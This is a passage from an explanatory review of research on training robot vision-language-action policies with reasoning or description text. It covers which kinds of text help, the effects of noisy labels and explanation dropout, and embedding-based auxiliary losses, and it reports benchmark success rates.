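| Subtask, movement and gripper path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| Everything | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Text about movement improved performance, while text about goals, plans or general reasoning slightly reduced performance when used alone. Similarly, agents in grid worlds had learned more from predicting their position than from predicting their goal.

The annotation program derives both useful kinds of text from what the robot does next. "Move left 4 cm, keep gripper open" is a rough version of the action the policy is about to output, and the gripper path shows where that action leads. Both are more like intermediate steps in a calculation than reasons. A plan, by contrast, stays the same for the whole task and gives little information about the next half-second of movement.

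Adding reasons to the movement text raised its gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points, but differences of about one point mean little here. In another comparison from the same work, the same model without any text averaged 24.4 per cent on VLABench, 5.4 points above the baseline of 19.0. The training settings may have differed, but this gap is larger than the gain from any single kind of text.

These policies learned to write the text before acting, so the gains may come partly from having the text available while acting. A stricter test would train on one kind of text at a time and hide it from the action expert, as in TacitVLA.

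Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* that fixed templates, which set the parts of the reasoning in advance, make policies process irrelevant information. Their model instead generates its own reasoning and keeps training on the kinds that best predict successful control. These kinds can differ between types of robot.

### Noisy labels and explanation dropout

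Object and gripper positions did little harm in the first column of the table but a lot in the second. The benchmark's labels come from replaying the tasks in a simulator, which provides every object's position, while the labels for Bridge come from automatic detectors. The detected box around a cup may jump sideways between two consecutive images that look almost identical, so the network has to predict different numbers from nearly the same input. The researchers call this "CoT contamination".

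Explanation dropout removed most of the damage, reducing the loss caused by object positions from 6.1 to 1.0 points. In this version, each training example keeps its reasoning with a probability of one half, and a marker in the input indicates whether the model should write any. Dropout halves the number of noisy targets and trains the policy to act without them, but the experiment does not separate these two effects. Even with dropout, both kinds of positions did slightly worse than no text.

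More reasoning data did not help the models that wrote text and action as one sequence, even with dropout. Training first on Bridge raised their average on VLABench by about 0.6 points, but adding three more sources turned this gain into a loss of about 3.1 points. The researchers attribute the loss to errors in the text that carry over into the action, though a mismatch between the robots across the sources could also have caused it. By contrast, their own policy, ERVLA, improved steadily as they added data.

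Like TacitVLA, ERVLA uses a separate action network, and by default it acts without writing any text. Adding reasoning to its training data raised its success rate from 70.8 to 86.9 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changed cameras, lighting and layouts, and from 40.9 to 53.2 per cent on VLABench.

The gains from training on reasoning depend on the rest of the design. ERVLA's language model also learns to propose several possible movements and to estimate how wrong each one is. When the researchers removed this part but kept the reasoning, success on LIBERO-Plus dropped to 61.9 per cent. Again, reasoning worked best when the same features were also trained to predict actions.

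The benefit also varied with the underlying language model. The same work compares nine models with and without the full reasoning text, using explanation dropout. With the reasoning text, the two models weakest on general image-and-language tests scored 5.0 and 5.5 points lower on VLABench, while the other seven scored between 2 and 12 points higher. Explanations had also helped the more capable models and hurt the weakest in the tests with planted cues.

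On real robots, ERVLA completed 55 per cent of its tasks, only slightly more than the 53 per cent for π0.5, a strong competing policy. The largest gap was on indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", where ERVLA succeeded 42 per cent of the time and π0.5 31 per cent. With 25 trials for each policy, the gap amounts to about three trials. π0.5 had also trained on some reasoning, so these results do not compare training on reasoning with training without it.

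### Different descriptions for different tasks

How useful a description is can depend on the task as well as the policy. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, had a vision-language model describe existing recordings in four ways and trained a separate policy on each kind of description. Their system, DeMiAn, mainly uses the text as input, adding it to the robot's instruction. The table shows success rates on one set of simulated tasks, for which the policies were trained without a loss for predicting the text.

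| Task | Instruction only | Movement | Scene | Arm position | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 38% | 47% | 49% | 42% | 48% |
| Pick up and place | 64% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Place next to another object | 16% | 17% | 19% | 14% | 23% |
| Choose by colour | 41% | 46% | 40% | 45% | 39% |

Every kind of description raised success at picking up objects but lowered it at picking and placing them. Reasoning was best when the robot had to put one object beside another. On a second set of 17 kitchen tasks, descriptions of movement raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38 to 75 per cent. They also raised success at closing a toaster oven from 60 to 74 per cent, whereas reasoning lowered it to 40 per cent.

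Choosing the best description for each kitchen task would give an average success rate of 52 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the plain instruction and 46 per cent for movement text. The 52 per cent figure is probably too high, because the best descriptions were picked after the results were in, and with 100 trials per task, some came out ahead by chance.

The ranking also changed with the method. Kim, Wang and colleagues trained one policy on a mixture of all four descriptions and plain instructions, then gave it one kind of description at a time. Reasoning now did best, at 50.1 per cent, and movement did worst, at 46.1, though both beat the plain instruction, at 44.3. So the best kind of description may vary even on the same tasks. A small model that learned to write a suitable description for each task reached 50.4 per cent, hardly more than always supplying reasoning.

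This evidence concerns what a policy can use when it receives the text as input. Training on the kitchen tasks included a small loss for predicting the description, but the network could see the whole description while predicting it and could partly copy the answer. The gains are therefore weak evidence about descriptions as auxiliary targets.

### Predicting the meaning instead of the words

In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce Latent Semantic Scaffolding, which uses an embedding of the explanation as the target so that the policy isn't rewarded for exact wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

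A language model first explains the physical causes at work in a recording, and a frozen text encoder turns the explanation into an embedding e. During training, a small additional network converts the policy's internal features for an action into a list of the same length, g. The loss is

L = L_task + 0.1 · (1 − cosine of the angle between g and e)

The second term is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0.1 when they are at right angles. After training, the developers discard the extra network and the text encoder, so the robot runs as fast as before.

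Li and colleagues compared two versions of the loss. One uses a single embedding for the whole recording. The other divides the recording into approaching, gripping, rotating and withdrawing, and matches each phase of the action to the explanation of that phase. They applied the loss to 500 recordings of people adjusting a bottle, then trained the policies on simulated robots. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

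| Use of the explanation | Adjusting a bottle | Shaking a bottle | Moving a can next to a pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| Input | 71% | – | – |
| Words to predict | 74% | – | – |
| One embedding for the whole recording | 85% | 39% | 19% |
| One embedding for each phase | 90% | 54% | 26% |
| Embedding of the plain instruction | 58% | – | – |

Predicting the words did slightly worse than using no explanation, while predicting their embeddings did better. The embedding for each phase also helped on the two tasks where the policy had no explanations. With 100 trials, a difference of five points may be due to chance, but the gap between 58 and 85 per cent is too large for that. The additional loss alone clearly doesn't explain the improvement, because the choice of text made so much difference.

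It is less clear whether the reasons in the text made that difference. Explanations of gripping are somewhat alike and differ from explanations of withdrawing, so the embeddings also indicate which phase the policy is in. Li and colleagues found that the best policy's features separated the phases about twice as strongly as those of the policy trained with one embedding per recording. A policy that predicted only the names of the four phases might have learned the same thing, but they did not train one.
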